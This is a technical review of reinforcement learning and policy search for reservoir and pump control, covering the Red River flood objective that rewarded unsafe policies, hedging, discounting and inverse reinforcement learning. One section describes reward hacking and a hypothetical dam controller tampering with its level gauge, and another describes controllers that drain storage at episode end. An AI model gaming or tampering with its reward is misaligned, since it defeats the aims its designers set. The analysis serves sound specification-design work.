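A designer can also leave a conventional controller in charge and let a learned policy make only small adjustments, an approach called residual reinforcement learning. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* applies this to a simulated plant that must draw a set average power in each five-minute block. A conventional controller opens and closes the vanes that regulate the flow. The learned policy adjusts only the pump's speed, between 46 and 54 hertz, to improve efficiency and reduce wear.

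| | Conventional controller alone | With learned speed correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average power error, normal hour | 0.191 MW | 0.300 MW |
| Wear index, normal hour | 0.0134 | 0.0036 |
| Average power error, demanding hour | 1.164 MW | 1.179 MW |
| Wear index, demanding hour | 0.0156 | 0.0068 |

The speed stays between 46 and 54 hertz whatever the policy has learned. The paper argues that this makes the worst case certifiable, because the vanes can always compensate. The plant's figures partly support this: at 70 megawatts, the top of the normal range, the vanes need to be only about 70% open at the lowest speed, so they have room to adjust. But limiting the speed command does not bound the resulting power error. The correction raised the average error by 57% in the normal hour, and the conventional controller alone missed its target by more than a megawatt in the demanding hour.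 The tests also used only trained policies. A speed command that deliberately swung between the two extremes would have tested the worst case better.

Small corrections to a reservoir's releases can add up. Suppose a fixed schedule releases 10 units a week from the small reservoir, and a learned policy may change this by up to 2. If the policy holds back 2 units every week for twelve weeks, storage ends 24 units higher than it would under the schedule alone, which takes up more than half of the 39 units of flood space. A conventional controller that responds to the actual water level would correct for this, but a fixed schedule would not, so the designer should limit the total correction over the season as well as each week's.

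### What a "hard constraint" restricts

*Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* trains controllers for one reservoir and for chains of two and five. Its "hard constraint" applies to the value network, the neural network that estimates the long-run reward from each water level. In control engineering, by contrast, the term usually means a limit that the system must never cross.

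The constraint forces the slope of that estimate to be exactly zero at the top and bottom of each reservoir's range. The designers do this by feeding the level into the network through cosine functions, which are flat at both ends of the range. Their soft version instead penalises any slope at the ends during training. Neither version specifies which releases the controller should avoid.

The simulator keeps the water levels within their range. When a level would pass a limit, the equations correct it by exactly as much as necessary, even for a controller trained with no constraint. A real reservoir has no such mechanism. If the small reservoir starts a week at 95, receives 60 and releases 20, the balance gives 134. A simulator of this kind would report a level within the range, and the other 34 units would vanish. In the equations for the chains, only the chosen release flows on to the next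 reservoir, so the water removed at an upstream reservoir never reaches the one below.

Constraining the network made training more stable, especially for the longer chains. But in the single-reservoir experiment, the policy sometimes moved to the edge of the range during training and stayed there for a long time, especially with the hard constraint. The problem disappeared in the later experiments, where the reward included a penalty for approaching the edge.

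## Flood objectives that reward the wrong policy

A simulation of the Red River in northern Vietnam provides a clear, documented example of specification failure in reservoir control. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) optimised the operation of four dams under four versions of the same aims. The version meant to be very cautious about floods produced policies that kept the reservoirs high and generated plenty of electricity, but several of these policies failed to protect Hanoi against the 100-year flood, the water level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year.

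The researchers used direct policy search, not reinforcement learning. Most of the lesson still applies, because the main fault was in the objective, and training a reinforcement learning agent on that objective would push it towards the same policies.

### Four dams above Hanoi

Two of the reservoirs, Son La and Hoa Binh, are on the Da River, which supplies about half of the system's flow. Son La is upstream of Hoa Binh. The smaller Thac Ba and Tuyen Quang reservoirs are on other tributaries. Together the four hold 22.67 billion cubic metres and can generate 4,782 megawatts. Hoa Binh matters most for flood protection because it is the last reservoir before Hanoi on the largest tributary. Its designers intended it to lower the highest flood peak on record at Hanoi from 14.8 metres to 13.3 metres, just below the top of the city's 13.4-metre dikes. The city's flood alarm levels are 6 and 11.25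 metres.

Each candidate policy was a formula with 176 adjustable numbers. It used the storage in the four reservoirs, the total inflow and the date to set each reservoir's daily release. The search tested about 32 million candidates for each version of the objectives, using synthetic inflows modelled on records from 1960 to 2010.

### Four versions of the same aims

The objectives in all four versions were more hydropower, smaller water shortages and less flooding at Hanoi. The versions differed in how they turned thousands of simulated days into a score.

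| Version | Simulated inflows | Score for power and shortages | Score for flooding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | Daily average in the worst run | Average daily damage in the worst run |
| Worst 1% | 1,000 runs of one year | Daily average in a 1-in-100 bad year | River peak in a 1-in-100 bad year, capped at the dike height |
| Average | 1,000 runs of one year | Average over all years | Same as for the worst 1% |
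| Average with steady power | 1,000 runs of one year | Average over all years, plus a score for variation in energy between years | Same as for the worst 1% |

The last three versions also scored how long the river stayed above 6 metres once it had crossed that level.

Vietnamese authorities helped shape the worst-case version. The agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, and the national committee for flood control suggested the damage curve. Damage is zero up to a water level of 6 metres, then rises in a straight line to 75,000 units at 11.25 metres. Above that, it follows a fourth-power formula and climbs very steeply as the water nears the top of the dikes. A policy's flood score was its average daily damage in the worst of 50 simulated 20-year runs.

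Quinn and colleagues blame the failure on minimising "expected flood damages". The phrase is easy to misread because the worst-case version was the one that averaged damage, while the version called "average" scored floods by their yearly peak.

### What the cautious objective produced

The worst-case policies did well on every version's hydropower score and badly on the 100-year flood. That alone proves little, because the worst-case version had no cap on flooding and the search returned a Pareto set, which was bound to include some policies that favored hydropower over flood control.

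Even the best flood policy from the worst-case version overtopped the dikes more often than its counterpart from the worst-1% version, although overtopping was rare under both. Quinn and colleagues also compared three policies from the worst-case version: the best for power, the best for floods and a compromise. All three produced similar water levels at Hanoi, close to those under the worst-1% version's power-first policy. A government that chose a compromise from the worst-case version, expecting it to protect against floods, would have gotten very little protection.

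The compromise policy stored most of the early monsoon water to keep the water level above the turbines high. It kept Hoa Binh high and relied on the much smaller Thac Ba for flood protection. Once the large reservoirs filled, they had to release all further inflow, and the river at Hanoi rose quickly while the small reservoirs still had room. The river sometimes overtopped the dikes before all the reservoirs were full. Under the compromise policy from the worst-1% version, the reservoirs released water as they filled, and the river overtopped the dikes only when total storage was at its maximum.

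Experienced researchers missed this weakness at first. Giuliani, Quinn and colleagues solved the worst-case version in *Scalable multi-objective control for large scale water resources systems under uncertainty* and presented their method as a way to find robust policies. They discovered the weakness when they tested the policies on a larger set of inflows.

### How averaging hid the floods

A day at 11.25 metres has a penalty of 75,000 units, but averaged over the 7,300 days of a 20-year run, it adds only about 10 to the flood score. The search was set to ignore differences in that score smaller than 275, so a policy could put Hanoi at its second alarm level for 26 more days in 20 years without exceeding that threshold.

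The steep curve gives higher water a much larger daily penalty, as intended. But averaging the penalties hides the difference between one very bad day and many moderate ones. A single day with a penalty of 2 million units affects the score about as much as 27 days at 11.25 metres, even though the dikes hold on all 27.

Dry years dilute the damage further. Suppose a flood raises one year's average daily damage to 10,000 units and the other 19 years have none. The average for the run is 500. Taking the worst of the 50 runs doesn't undo this, because each run's number is already a 20-year average.

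The lower part of the curve even penalises precautions. Operators have to release water early to keep space in the reservoirs, and this holds the river moderately high for weeks. At 7 metres, the penalty is about 14,300 units a day, so a policy that kept the river there for 100 days every monsoon would add about 3,900 to its average daily penalty. One day of disaster in 20 years would need a penalty of more than 28 million units to add as much.

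The steep curve also made the scores noisy. Fifty runs of 20 years contain 1,000 simulated years, and a flood that comes once in 1,000 years on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. A policy's score therefore depended heavily on the few extreme floods that happened to be in the sample. When Quinn and colleagues repeated the test with 5,000 runs, the damage score got worse for nearly every policy, as expected, because the worst of 5,000 runs is usually worse than the worst of 50. The more serious problem was that the ranking changed, and some policies that had looked poor did relatively well. The worst-case hydropower score also fell, but the ranking on that score barely changed, because energy output can't fall below a minimum, while flood damage has no upper limit.

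More simulation would reduce the noise but not remove the averaging, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Policies from the worst-1% version also had low damage scores, even though nobody had optimised them for damage. So the written objective did not rule out safe policies, and a less noisy search might have found more of them.

### The repaired objective and its price

The repaired objective uses only the river's highest level at Hanoi in each simulated year, measured in metres above 11.25 metres, so calm days can't offset a severe flood. The flood score is the 99th percentile of these yearly peaks, which only 1% of years exceed. The search minimises this score and rejects any policy that scores above 2.15 metres, because the dikes are 13.4 metres high (11.25 + 2.15).

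The worst-1% policies kept the 100-year flood below the top of the dikes both in the original simulations and in 100,000 new simulated years. The policy with the best flood score let the river rise above 6 metres more often than the others did, but above 11.25 metres less often. Under that policy, residents would see high water more often but face a smaller chance of disaster. Longer periods of high water also put sustained pressure on the dikes.

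The worst-1% policies protected against floods but scored poorly on average hydropower, partly because they kept more flood space empty. They were also optimised for energy in a bad year rather than an average one. The version that optimised average energy kept the same flood objective and produced more energy, but its flood peaks got worse on new inflows, which Quinn and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

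The cap amounts to a chance constraint that limits the probability of overtopping to 1% a year. Unlike CVaR, it does not account for how far the water rises above the dikes. Quinn and colleagues found that lowering the 100-year water level also made larger floods less likely in their system, but this may not be true elsewhere. They suggest estimating the damage from rarer events, such as the 500-year flood, after the search has finished. At the 1% limit, the city, which has 6.5 million people according to Giuliani and colleagues, would still have an 18% chance of at least one overtopping in 20 years.

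The experiment can't show which change helped most. Between the worst-case and worst-1% versions, the researchers replaced average damage with the yearly peak, shortened the runs, replaced the worst run with a percentile, and added a cap and a score for recovery time. The arithmetic of averaging is a strong reason to credit the yearly peak, but testing one change at a time would settle the question.

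### Scoring policies on rival objectives

Quinn and colleagues exposed the failure by scoring every policy on the objectives of all four versions, including those it had not been optimised for. They scored the policies on the inflows used in the search and again on a new set 100 times as large. Comparing the two sets of scores helps to distinguish a bad objective from a bad policy.

| Score | Policies that got worse on new inflows | Likely cause |
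| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case flood damage | Nearly all, whatever they were optimised for | The score itself is unstable |
| 100-year flood peak | Mainly those from the two average versions | These policies overfitted |
| Average energy | Hardly any | None; the score is reliable |

Testing one policy this way over 100,000 years takes about as much computing as 100 of the search's 32 million steps, so testing 1,000 policies would add only about 0.3% to the computing the search needs.

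Comparing policies under rival objectives exposes a flawed objective only if one of the rivals measures the right thing. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the Red River policies would have looked acceptable on the worst-case scores alone. Consulting the authorities had not prevented the problem. They supplied the alarm levels and the damage curve and knew what they wanted to avoid, but no one could predict how a search would respond to a particular formula. All the rival scores also depend on the same simulator, so an error in it affects every score.

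Quinn, Reed and colleagues later used the repaired objective in a study of climate change, *Exploring How Changing Monsoonal Dynamics and Human Pressures Challenge Multireservoir Management* (2018). They kept the 99th percentile and the 2.15-metre cap, and wrote that the resulting policies would inform guidelines the Vietnamese government was developing. This reuse shows the group's confidence in the repair but does not independently confirm it.

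Dobson (2018), in *Uncertainty in modelling and optimising operations of reservoir systems*, applied rival framings to a British reservoir system shared by two water companies. Dobson varied the model's assumptions, such as whether the companies cooperate, rather than the form of a flood objective. Ignoring the other company changed the estimated pumping cost by up to £200 a day, about a quarter of the total. Optimising under several sets of assumptions at once produced more robust policies, which partly counters the Red River result. Designing for bad cases can work as long as the score for a bad case is stable and measures the outcomes people fear.

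### Reward gaming as a formal notion

Researchers in AI call this kind of specification failure reward hacking or reward gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the long-run score of policy π on the written objective, and J₂(π) its score on the true one. The two objectives are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

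J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy can improve the written score while making the true one worse.

Suppose the written objective for the Red River is low average damage, and the true objective is that the dikes hold. Over 20 years, policy X keeps the river at 11.25 metres for 40 days and never overtops the dikes. Policy Y overtops them on one day, causing 2 million units of damage, and causes no other damage. Average daily damage is 411 units under X and 274 under Y, so Y does better on the written objective but worse on the true one, and one such reversal is enough to make the pair of objectives hackable.

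Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable in standard reinforcement learning. If the policies considered include every way of choosing actions at random, two objectives escape it only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The reason is that each long-run score is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F counts how often the policy does so, with later occasions discounted. The two objectives apply different weights to the same counts. Unless the weights point in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. If the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, useful objectives that can't be hacked always exist.

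The definition fits the Red River case, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because the highest of 50 averages is not a weighted sum of this kind. Even where the theorem applies, Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since a search may never come across the harmful policies. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which learning programs trained on deliberately imperfect rewards exploited them in five of nine settings. In some cases the true score first rose with the written one, then suddenly collapsed, so early success is weak evidence that an objective is sound.

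Gaming differs from reward tampering, in which a program corrupts the process that produces its reward. A dam controller would be tampering if it learned to open the gate beside the level gauge because the local dip in the water lowers the reading. No tampering occurred on the Red River, where the simulator reported water levels as intended but the reward formula gave too little weight to the dangerous ones.

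The worst-case version failed at its stated aim of being especially averse to floods. The true objective is arguably a choice, though. Vietnam's trade ministry wanted as much hydropower as possible, and the repaired policies do worse by that standard.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Some researchers consider direct policy search a form of reinforcement learning. Zaniolo, Giuliani and Castelletti, in *Neuro-Evolutionary Direct Policy Search for Multi-Objective Optimal Control*, call it one of the most widely applied reinforcement learning methods. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) traces it to reinforcement learning work by Williams in 1992 and by Rosenstein and Barto in 2001. But Quinn and colleagues did not train a controller with PPO or a similar algorithm, so applying their result to a controller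 trained that way is an inference.

The danger that averaging hides bad outcomes should be at least as great in reinforcement learning, because standard methods always maximise the average total reward. Khojaste and colleagues make the same point about planning with average costs, where designers have to add risk aversion separately.

Published reservoir rewards add up penalties over time. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014), the flood penalty at each step is the height of the lake above a threshold of 50, so one step at 60 receives the same total penalty as ten steps at 51. In *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient*, the reward for two linked reservoirs sums deviations from target levels over time. The dam problem of Salaorni and colleagues adds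 an overflow term to the other rewards every day.

A single reward can also hide the trade-off between hydropower, water supply and flood protection. Quinn and colleagues kept these objectives separate because one can unexpectedly dominate a weighted sum. A government comparing the policies in a Pareto set could at least see that all of them left the dikes exposed, provided someone had scored them on that exposure.

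The noise problem applies less directly to ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises an average, because an average is steadier than the worst of 50 runs. However, Giuliani and colleagues argue that evolutionary search copes better with noisy scores than gradient-based methods do, because it only has to rank candidates. PPO and DDPG both rely on gradients, which means estimating the direction in which small changes improve the score, so a steep damage curve could harm their training more.

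A weak learner, like those Osika and colleagues tested on the Nile, might also fail to find the flaw. A better algorithm or a longer training run could still find the harmful policy later under the same reward.

Designers can build the yearly peak into a learning controller's reward. They include the year's highest level so far in the state, and penalise the controller only when the river exceeds that level, by the amount of the increase. Suppose that penalties start at 11.25 metres and Hanoi's level on four flood days is 11.5, 12.4, 12.0 and 12.9 metres. The penalties are 0.25, 0.90, 0 and 0.50, which add up to 1.65, exactly the height of the peak above 11.25 metres. The total matches the peak only without discounting, which is reasonable for one-year episodes. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) presents a more general method, in which the reward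 is a function of statistics of the whole simulated path. A yearly maximum could be one of those statistics, although the paper's own examples include pension withdrawals.

Penalising new highs minimises the average yearly peak rather than the 1-in-100 peak. The Red River cap needs a separate cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The cost is 1 on the first day of the year that the river passes 13.4 metres, and 0 on every other day. Its yearly total, averaged over many years, is the yearly chance of overtopping, so limiting that average to 0.01 reproduces the cap. Training would be noisy, as with large penalties, because the cost is so rarely 1.

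Learned controllers need to be tested on many more years than most studies use. Salaorni and colleagues tested their dam controller on 13 years, which have only a 12% chance of including a 100-year flood. The 2014 benchmark trained policies on 100 episodes and evaluated them on 100,000, so large tests are feasible, but it evaluated them on the same two objectives used in training.

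## Drought objectives, long horizons and operators' unwritten aims

The main precaution against a drought is to hold water back, which has drawbacks long before anyone knows whether it will help. Small differences in how engineers write the reward determine whether a learned controller holds water back at all.

### When to accept a shortage early

Suppose a reservoir holds 10 units of water and will receive no inflow for two seasons, and the towns it supplies need 10 units each season. The operators can release everything in the first season and leave a shortage of 10 in the second, or release 5 in each. The better choice depends on how the objective counts shortages.

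| Cost of a shortage | One shortage of 10 | Two shortages of 5 | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its size | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Its size squared | 100 | 50 | Two small ones |
| 1 for any shortage, whatever its size | 1 | 2 | One large one |

Releasing 5 each time is hedging. The linear cost in the first row gives no reason to hedge. The third row favors the opposite, and it resembles a common measure of water supply, the share of months with full delivery. Draper and Lund (2004), in *Optimal Hedging and Carryover Storage Value*, note that when each extra unit of shortage costs less than the one before, the best rule makes shortages as rare as possible but tends to make them as large as possible. They expect each extra unit to cost more in practice, because users give up their least valuable water first.

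Uncertainty weakens the case for hedging. Suppose the second season has a 50% chance of bringing plenty of water and a 50% chance of bringing none. Holding back x units now has an expected squared cost of

x² + 0.5 × (10 − x)²

which is lowest at x = 3.3. The expected cost is then 33, compared with 50 if the operators release everything at once. If the chance of a dry second season is only 20%, the best amount to hold back falls to 1.7. With a linear cost, each unit held back costs 1 point now and saves at most half a point on average later, so the best policy is to release everything. Draper and Lund credit Hashimoto and colleagues (1982) with the general result that under a linear cost nothing beats the standard operating policy, the textbook rule from the Folsom comparison. They add that hedging pays only where dry periods tend to persist. On a river where a very wet season always followed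 a dry one, the saved water would just spill.

Cubing the unmet demand instead of squaring it, with the same 20% chance of a dry season, raises the best amount to hold back from 1.7 units to 3.1, so the choice of exponent nearly doubles the cut users take today. The Lake Como test problem of Salaorni and colleagues subtracts the unmet demand from the reward without raising it to a power, so only its separate penalty for a low lake favors cutting deliveries early.

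### The two-point rule

Engineers often write hedging as a two-point rule. Let A be the water available in a period, meaning storage plus expected inflow minus evaporation. Up to the first point, the operators release all of it. Between the two points, the release rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of water. From the second point on, users get their full demand. For the small reservoir, which has to supply 10 a week, the points might be 6 and 30, with this rule between them:

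release = 6 + (A − 6) / 6

With 18 available, the rule releases 8 and keeps 10, while the standard policy would release 10. Draper and Lund trace the two-point form to Bayazit and Unal (1990) and to Srinivasan and Philipose (1996).

Their own contribution is to derive the rule from the value of stored water. If B(D) is the benefit of delivering D now and C(S) is the expected benefit of carrying S into the future, the best split of the available water satisfies

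dB/dD = dC/dS

so the last unit delivered is worth exactly as much as the last unit stored. When both benefits are quadratic, the release that solves this equation is a straight line in A, which produces the two-point rule. In their numerical example the full demand is 8. With exactly 8 available, the equation gives a release of 3.8 and leaves 4.2 in storage.

Draper and Lund conclude that a two-point rule may be close to optimal in a wide range of circumstances for reservoirs that only supply water. In *Is drought protection possible without compromising flood protection?*, Ho and Ehret cite this as a finding that the rule is optimal in most cases, which is a stronger claim than the derivation supports. Ho and Ehret simulated 30 flood-protection reservoirs in southern Germany that would also store water for dry spells. The benefit ranged from almost nothing to a cut of nearly 95% in water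 deficits over 24 years. These are best-case results because the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of coming floods.

A two-point rule is a useful baseline for a learned controller because it has only two numbers to tune, so direct policy search can find good values quickly and anyone can read the result. The learned policies at Folsom hedged but were compared with a standard policy that did not, so a two-point rule could probably have achieved part of their advantage in the worst year.

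### How the discount factor hides a drought

Even with a squared cost, a learning controller may not hedge, because the discount factor γ shrinks distant losses. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a loss one year away keeps about 2.6% of its weight, and a loss two years away keeps less than 0.1%. This is equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 3,800%.

If the two dry seasons in the earlier example are a year apart and the second is known in advance to be dry, the best policy without discounting holds back 5 of the 10 units. If the later loss is given a weight of 2.6%, the best policy holds back only a quarter of a unit. This discounting leads to the same decision as believing that the second drought had only a 2.6% chance of happening. The controller would leave the town with almost no water in the second season, even though it had correctly solved the problem it was given.

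For a loss two years away to keep half its weight, the daily discount factor γ has to be about 0.99905. Raising the factor from 0.99 to this value makes learning much harder. A controller's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 days at 0.99 and about 1,050 days at 0.99905. The total reward being maximised then depends on nearly three years of weather, which can easily hide the effect of one day's release. Algorithms such as DDPG and SAC also estimate long-run reward partly from their own estimate for the next day, so a steady error of 1 point per step can add up to 100 points at 0.99 and 1,050 at 0.99905. Each training run also has to cover several years, or it will end before the loss occurs.

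Longer time steps avoid much of this. With monthly decisions, a discount factor of about 0.97 gives a reward two years away half its weight, and the effective horizon is only 35 steps. But monthly decisions are too slow for floods, so a dam needs a slow controller to set the seasonal plan and a faster one to operate within it.

The right discount factor depends on how long the reservoir takes to fill and empty. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses 0.99 with hourly steps for a pumped-storage plant whose upper reservoir fills in under six hours. That is reasonable, because a loss a day away keeps 79% of its weight. The same setting would be unsuitable for a reservoir that stores winter rain for the summer, because a loss one month away would keep only 0.07% of its weight.

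A designer can also make the penalty arrive earlier. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* does this for three Oregon reservoirs that Portland General Electric runs together with wind and solar power. The utility keeps total storage within a seasonal band, which is low from November to January, rises from February to April, and stays high through the dry months. If storage leaves the band during training, the year ends immediately and the controller earns nothing for the remaining days. A policy that runs the reservoirs down in March therefore loses revenue from the next day on, long before any summer shortage. The timing matters because the study uses daily steps and leaves most training settings at the defaults of OpenAI's Spinning Up library, where γ is 0.99.

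These effects follow from arithmetic. Training the same reservoir controller with several discount factors and testing each version on long droughts would show how much the effects matter in practice.

### Water left over when the episode ends

Water still in storage when a training episode ends usually earns no reward, so a controller that can detect the approaching end has an incentive to use it up.

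Suppose a town uses 2,000 cubic metres of water a day, and its tank starts the day with 800 and must never fall below 300. If the controller ends the day with 800 in the tank, it has to pump 2,000. If it ends with 300, it pumps only 1,500 and appears to save 25%. It can do this only once, because the next day starts with no spare water, and the pumps then have to follow demand through the most expensive hours.

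The worry that a learned controller will drain a tank or reservoir at the end of an episode rests mainly on reasoning, since clear reports of this are hard to find, but some published set-ups would allow it. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* uses one-day episodes of 96 steps. At each step, the reward gives 70% of its weight to keeping six tanks within their limits and 30% to energy cost. (The printed formula adds the energy term, which would reward high costs, so this is presumably a sign error.) A tank just above its lower limit scores as well as a half-full one, and the reward has no term for the final levels. The controller also receives the time as an input, so it could learn to cut energy costs by pumping less late in the day.

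That controller cut costs by 0.2% compared with past operation over 330 test cases. If the tanks hold half a day's demand, ending each test with them 0.4% of capacity lower than the operators did would cut pumping by the same 0.2%. A cost difference this small means little unless the controller and the operators finish with the same amount of water in the tanks.

Donâncio and colleagues start each episode at the tank level where the last one ended, so the controller has to operate from any low level it leaves behind. This doesn't remove the incentive to drain the tank if the program still scores each day separately. Their reward also penalises a low tank at every step, which directly discourages draining it.

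Designers can add a final-storage value that rewards each unit of water left at the end, require a minimum final level, or lengthen the episodes so that the last stretch is a smaller part of the total. The dam problem in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) runs for 1,080 days, and the water stored at its flood threshold would meet only 30 days of demand, so draining it at the end can gain little. In the pumped-storage study, the test lasts 14 years, and selling the half-reservoir of water that the plant starts with would bring in a single gain of about €260 at the average price. Many training programs can also treat the last step as an interruption and add the controller's estimate of the reward still to come.

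A final-storage value works badly if it is the same for every unit of water. If stored water is worth slightly more than water in use, the controller hoards it, and if it is worth slightly less, the controller drains the reservoir. Draper and Lund show algebraically that a constant value per stored unit leads back to a rule that releases water up to a fixed target and saves none until that target is met. The value per unit has to fall as the reservoir fills, but it need not be exact. In Draper's earlier work on Californian reservoirs, many different value curves gave nearly optimal operation over a 73-year record.

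The Oregon study tested two of these remedies as daily guidance for a scheduling program. One learned policy set each reservoir's end-of-day storage target, and another set a dollar value for the water left. The utility currently aims to end each day at the level where it started. The researchers trained the policies on the 2022 water year, which runs from October to September, and simulated the next one.

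| Guidance for each day | Net revenue | Storage against the lower edge of the band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned end level | $326.0 million | Above it all year |
| Learned water value | $309.7 million | Below it three times, for up to two weeks |
| End where the day began | $323.3 million | Two long declines, the second still under way at the end of the year |

The learned end level did best because it controls storage directly, while a water value only influences it. Current practice lets storage drift, although it looks safe. When the wind and solar forecasts were too high, the reservoirs had to release extra water to make up the difference, and the lower level became the next day's target.

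With less wind and solar power in the system, current practice earned 1% to 2% more than the learned policy, partly because it released more water. Annual revenue doesn't include the value of water still in the reservoirs, so some of that lead came from using water that could have earned revenue the following year.

The band also constrains the policy less towards the end of the year. Leaving it forfeits the revenue of the remaining days, which shrinks to zero by 30 September, when the incentive to drain the reservoirs would be strongest. The policy did not drain them in the test, but a penalty for low storage on the last day would fix this weakness.

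### Aims that no manual states

UCLA Anderson Review's *The New Math for Reservoir Management Amid Climate Change* describes a model by Caro, Glanzer and Rajaram for managing California's reservoirs to keep the long-run cost of shortages low. In the Sacramento River Basin, their policy cut the average cost of water from last-resort sources by 40% compared with current policy, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Sacramento River Basin serves as test case for conserving water*. A gap that large could mean that the present rules hedge poorly against drought, or that operators pursue aims that the shortage cost leaves out.

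Operators sometimes depart from their written rules. In spring 2007, as the flood season gave way to the dry season, the operator of Lake Mendocino in California kept more water than the rule curve allowed. Garcia, Yu and colleagues suggest in *Weathering water extremes and cognitive biases in a changing climate* that an earlier drought may explain this, and they use a simple model of the operator to explore the idea. One version of the model only steers storage back towards the rule curve. Three others also respond to past floods and shortages, giving more weight to the most severe, the most frequent and the most recent events respectively.

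The version that strictly follows the rule fitted the 1995 to 2020 record worst. The versions based on frequent and recent events fitted plausibly. However, each of the three had an extra term to fit the data, so some improvement was to be expected. Garcia and colleagues say they were not trying to prove that any particular bias was present.

Gautam, Park and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the same researchers, took the question further in *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans*, using a larger model inspired by the same lake. The three Latin names in the title stand for an operator who follows the formal rules, one who relies on past experience, and one who acts on forecasts. The team simulated these traits and combinations of them to see how each would affect floods and droughts over the long term.

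This time the best match to real behaviour was an operator who follows the rule curve but gives extra weight to a repeat of severe past events. At a lake where drought is the more common extreme, such an operator gradually adapts to drought but becomes more exposed to floods. Adding forecasts to the operating decisions may reduce this trade-off.

The two studies disagree about which memories matter most, so the exact bias is uncertain, but they agree that the written rule alone does not explain what happened. A controller trained to follow the rule curve at Lake Mendocino would drop a precaution against drought that the operators had been taking, while one trained to copy the operators would keep both the precaution and the greater exposure to floods that comes with it.

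"Bias" may also be too strong a word. The rule-following operator is the standard for perfect rationality, so any departure counts as a distortion, even one with a good reason. An operator who saves water in a spring with no storms in the forecast may be judging the risk better than one who follows the curve.

### Inferring a reward from an operator's record

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover operators' unwritten aims from their recorded decisions by looking for a reward under which those decisions would have been the best. Copying the decisions directly is easier, but a policy that copies them may fail once the climate or the dam changes. A recovered reward can be used to train a new policy for the new conditions.

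The analyst usually lists the possible aims and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights follow from the idea that a satisfied operator could not improve the total by a small change in behaviour. Suppose that releasing slightly more each spring would improve a dam's flood score by 2 points and worsen its supply score by 1. If the operator is content with the present releases, the two effects must cancel:

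2 × (flood weight) = 1 × (supply weight)

With weights that add up to 1, flood control gets one third and supply gets two thirds.

Researchers applied this approach to Lake Como, using daily levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010. They first fitted a policy to the operator's decisions, then found the weights on three aims: meeting downstream demand, avoiding floods and avoiding drought. They also let the weights change over time and divided the record into five periods. The first two, up to 1959, cover the years after the dam's construction, when the operator seems to have been trying out policies and favoured flood control.

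| Period | Floods | Demand | Drought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole record | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 for demand and drought together | |
| 2003–2010 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The changes fit the lake's history, with its highest recorded flood in 1987 and extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. They also match the pattern Gautam and colleagues describe, in which the last great shock shapes the following years. An independent comparison with a set of computed trade-off policies supports the weights for the whole record. It showed that the historical operation was close to the best achievable, with very good flood control and large supply deficits.

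The details are less certain. The researchers chose five periods partly because they were easy to interpret. They wonder why the flood-averse period starts in 1989 and not in 1988, right after the flood. They also warn that when nearly all the weight is on one aim, the list of aims is usually poor, and the weight of 0.94 comes close to that. The flood and drought terms, as printed, depend only on the size of the release, although in the text they also depend on the lake level. If the program used the printed terms, a run of dry years, with little water to release, could look like a new concern about drought.

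### What a record mixes together

The main objection to the method is that an operator's record reflects habits, mistakes and legal duties as well as preferences. A program that assumes every decision was the best available will treat all of them as aims. If the law requires a dam to release 5 units a day for fish, the recovered reward may favour small releases. If the operator at Lake Mendocino overestimates the chance of another drought, the reward will overvalue stored water, and a controller trained on it will repeat the mistake more consistently than a person would. Even perfect decisions don't identify a single reward, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is always zero makes every policy equally good, including the recorded one.

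One reply is to allow for operators' mistakes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat both the preferences and the policy as unknown and estimate a probability for each possibility. In their experiments, the method accurately recovered preferences from behaviour that was not optimal, then found policies that served those preferences better than the original behaviour had. This is encouraging for occasional errors, which tend to cancel out over a long record, but a steady fear of drought does not cancel out and can be impossible to distinguish from a preference for full reservoirs using releases alone.

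Comparing several people can help to separate the two. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing experts with different levels of skill narrows the range of rewards that fit their behaviour. Such comparisons are rarely possible at dams, because one team usually runs the gates at a time and its successors face different weather. A utility could make the comparison in a training simulator by giving ten operators the same simulated drought.

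Legal duties are easier to handle because they are written down. An analyst can enter them as limits on actions, so the weights explain only the choices the operator was free to make. At Lake Como, this means leaving out days when the level alone determined the release. On other days, the operator's legal freedom varies from dam to dam.

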